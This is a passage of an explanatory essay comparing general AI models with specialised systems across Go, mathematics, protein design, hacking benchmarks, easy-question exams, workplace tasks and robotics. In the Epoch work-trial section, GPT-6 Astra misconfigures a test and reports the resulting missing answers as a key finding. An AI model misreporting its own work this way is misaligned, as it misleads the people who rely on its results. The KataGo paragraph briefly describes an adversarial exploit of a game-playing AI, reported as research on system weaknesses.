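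AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, solved a problem with more practical value. In 2020 it predicted the folded shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, in most cases about as accurately as laboratory methods. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold only predicts structures. A biologist still has to decide which protein to look at and what to do with the answer.

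Some specialists were also weaker at their own task than they looked. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit flaws in KataGo, a strong Go program built along the same lines as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and this position almost never arose in those games.

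DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to build one network for many kinds of task. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into a single stream of tokens, and trained a transformer with 1.2 billion weights to predict the next token. With the same weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On 450 of 604 control tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score.

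Gato could do many tasks, but not very well. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialised agents, so those agents had to be built first. Training on other tasks helped it learn some new ones, but not the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because the game's images looked unlike the rest of its training data. In 2022, an engineer who wanted the best result on a known task therefore still had good reason to build a specialised system.

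### Mathematics

A general model can match a specialised system because its training covered the same subject, because it uses specialised tools, or because skills it learned elsewhere carry over, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters most for unfamiliar tasks. A high score alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations applies.

The change is clearest in mathematics. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem using a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a program that works out what follows from them. AlphaProof solved three problems in algebra and number theory. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

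AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and learned by reinforcement learning from the proofs that passed. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand. The system also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. It needed up to three days for some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

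A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on that year's contest, enough for gold. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and stayed within the students' time limit. Neither needed Lean or a separate program for geometry.

This is good evidence that olympiad mathematics doesn't need a specialised system, but weaker evidence of transfer, because Google had given its model, a version of Gemini, a curated collection of worked solutions and some hints on how to approach such problems. AlphaProof, the 2024 system, also started from a pretrained language model, so it was less specialised than AlphaZero.

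*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists results that language models have helped to produce, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. General models now do the reasoning, while Lean, a specialised tool that was not trained, still checks the result.

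### Designing proteins

Protein design is a harder test, because strong specialised models exist and a laboratory can check the answers. RFdiffusion, for example, is a diffusion model that generates protein shapes instead of images. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code.

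The main laboratory experiment was about binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target and can be a starting point for drugs. It went like this:

1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target protein.
2. It worked out how a small protein might grip the target, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes.
3. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequence for each shape and chose which candidates to test.
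4. Onava, a protein company, tested the chosen designs in the laboratory.

Of 322 proteins designed by GPT-6.2, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. The comparison is rough because the two sets of targets only partly overlapped. Success also varied by target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, 18 of the 35 hits were for one target and one was for another.

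In computer tests the general models did better:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The internal model in the top row is an unreleased research system. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. oaoage notes that memorised answers may also have helped on some benchmarks.

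Redesigning existing proteins, where the model only had to vary a working design, went better in the laboratory than inventing new ones. Onava tested 182 new sequences for the loops that six nanobodies (small antibodies) use to grip their target, and 128 of them, or 70%, bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound.

The models remain weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Specialised structure-prediction tools also screened OpenAI's candidates before they were made. The experiment therefore shows a general model doing the creative part of a specialised system's work, at perhaps half that system's success rate and with specialised tools checking for mistakes.

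The model used programming and geometry to do biology, which is evidence of transfer. Its training surely covered a great deal of biology too, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. OpenAI had earlier taken a more specialised route with GPT-4b micro, which *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes as a small model trained on proteins together with information about their evolution and function. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, as language models do, but OpenAI warns that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value.

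Biologists seem to want both kinds of system. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. They mostly use language models for reviewing literature, writing and coding, so the general and specialised tools usually do different jobs in the same laboratory.

### A model without the hacking lessons

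Researchers could measure transfer directly by removing a subject from the training data and testing how much of the skill remains. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did something close to this for safety reasons when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

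The training material on attacking computers added 9.5 points, but the model trained without it still beat its predecessor by 48, about five-sixths of the total improvement. Those 48 points presumably came from general skill at programming and at long, methodical tasks, just as a patient person who understands how software works can find holes in it.

This is the best evidence of transfer among the three cases, because it compares training with and without the subject. But programming and hacking are closely related. Ordinary code, bug reports and security fixes contain much of what an attacker needs, and a filter for attack material would leave most of them in the training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model could pick up a skill with nothing like it in the data.

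General ability also varies by difficulty within one subject. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests this is due to distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. If that is right, K3 learned the common skills by imitation but not the rare ones.

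### Why "narrow" no longer fits

Zador and colleagues criticised systems trained from scratch for one task. Their criticism fits AlphaZero and the small puzzle-solving networks well, but not the leading systems of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model that fills in forms, does online research, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software with the same weights. The model can also learn an unfamiliar game from its context without further training.

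General models have also started to do well at games that require long-term strategy. In *Slay the Spire*, the player builds a deck of cards over many fights and has to plan around luck. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

General models aren't equally good at everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but led in software engineering with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two subject scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol,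 an older OpenAI model. Astra's abilities are uneven, but far less so than those of AlphaZero, which had no ability outside its game.

Part of the criticism still holds. Zador's self-driving car was dangerous because it could fail unpredictably on cases that a person would find easy. Broad training has made such failures rarer, but they are still hard to predict.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

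Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. Most benchmarks use hard questions and report how often a model succeeds. This one has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family repeats the same task with different names, numbers or images. A model answers every question six times.

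The model answers each of the four questions in a family six times. The family's strict score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from each question's six are all correct. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It was right in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one, so the family scores 33%.

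Small differences in ordinary accuracy therefore become large ones. Averages for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

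The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered only the original question in each family and got 90.8% right. The best models scored higher on a single try, though their score covers all four questions. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68% of the time, but people weren't asked to answer all four. The selection of questions also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its first question, and chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

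People and models find different things hard. On the candidate questions, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematics and procedures (76%). On the questions that made the final exam, models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images are among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

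That fits Moravec's idea that, in evolutionary terms, seeing is old and reasoning is recent. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudging a position or direction or miscounting. This is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include an image. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 questions designed to be easy for human eyes, from reading text to visual tracking.

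Thinking for longer helped with words and symbols far more than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 in vision. One possible reason is that the model reasons about a description of the image that has already lost the detail it needs, whereas a person can look at the image again. Achterberg and colleagues would see a need for long loops that let reasoning influence vision. An engineer would probably first try letting the model crop and enlarge the picture, which the exam's ban on tools ruled out.

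Either remedy may turn out to be unnecessary, because ordinary development seems to be closing the gap. GPT-6 Astra got 73.9% on the strict vision score, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 90.2%, which is higher than its own score for reasoning and language. The exam has only 51 vision families, so the margins of error are wide.

Another kind of error is closer to the old complaint about narrow training. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. KataGo's blind spot had a similar cause, since both systems relied on what was common in their training.

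### Work that nobody has turned into a test

Real jobs are harder to score, but Epoch has tried to do so with its own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. People graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that the task could safely be automated. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Every piece of work would have been sent back for revision or rejected.

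The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

A round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

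Preferring your own bad draft is a failure of judgement that more knowledge of charts or statistics would not fix. Still, Epoch is one employer with its own house style, and a person hired last week might not meet its standard either. The average also covers only tasks that models had not yet mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 already did it acceptably, usually in one try.

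The Remote Labor Index measures something similar with real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to web apps. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions. The improvement came from better general models and better software around them, without training a separate network for each trade.

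### Robots and animals

The argument from animals has always been strongest for physical skills, and the embodied Turing test, with its artificial beavers and squirrels, is a useful standard for them. Robots have improved at moving, handling objects and coping with new places, but much more at some of these than at others. The results below date from 2019 to 2025, so they are a minimum for what robots can do now.

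In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. Its controller learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, with deliberately unreliable terrain readings so that it would rely on the feel of its legs when its sensors were wrong. In 2023 a racing drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Both are specialised systems that learned by ordinary optimisation.

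The drone had a specialist's limits as well. A human pilot who clips a gate can often recover and finish the race, but Swift had no training in what to do after a crash. It also relied on the course looking the way it had during training, so a change in the lighting could cause it to make errors.

Animals do much better when something unexpected happens. Nathaniel Hunt and colleagues trained wild fox squirrels to leap for peanuts from artificial branches that bent by different amounts. The squirrels weighed the width of the gap against the bend of the branch when choosing where to jump, corrected their take-off after a few leaps from an unfamiliar branch, and landed without falling. A squirrel has years of practice at jumping and millions of years of evolution behind it, but it still adjusts to a new branch on its own in a handful of tries, when a bad fall could injure it.

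Animals still outperform robots at running, in agility, range and robustness, but it isn't obvious that the difference lies in the brain. In 2024, Samuel Burden and colleagues compared the power, frame, actuators, sensing and control of animals and robots, and found that engineered parts match or beat the biological ones with few exceptions. They concluded that animals are better at making the parts work together. This supports studying whole animals, as Zador and colleagues recommend, but offers little support for any particular learning rule or kind of neuron.

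In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest. The robot did nothing else, and an ordinary program planned the moves.

Broad training has most changed how well robots work in unfamiliar places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, a successor to the Pi0 model that resisted forgetting, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 2.4% of π0.5's training examples came from mobile robots doing household work. The rest included data from other robots, images and text, and performance dropped when the team left out the data from other robots. This is transfer from one body to another, which Gato mostly failed to show.

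Even so, putting dishes in a sink in a new house is a modest achievement by an animal's standards. A rat in a new house finds food, avoids predators, squeezes through unfamiliar gaps and remembers the way back. π0.5, by contrast, had people to give it instructions and put it back on course.

Two explanations of the remaining gap are currently hard to tell apart. Robots may lack something that animals have, such as circuits for balance and grasping that are ready near birth, or the ability to keep learning from every slip. Or they may lack data, because robot data is slow and expensive to collect. People have written text for thousands of years and put much of it online, but there is no comparable record of how it feels to catch a slipping glass. If the lack of data is the cause, robots should improve steadily as companies deploy more of them and pool the recordings, as general models did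 with text. If robots with plenty of data still needed hundreds of attempts to adjust to a bendy branch, the case for studying the squirrel's biological mechanisms would be much stronger.
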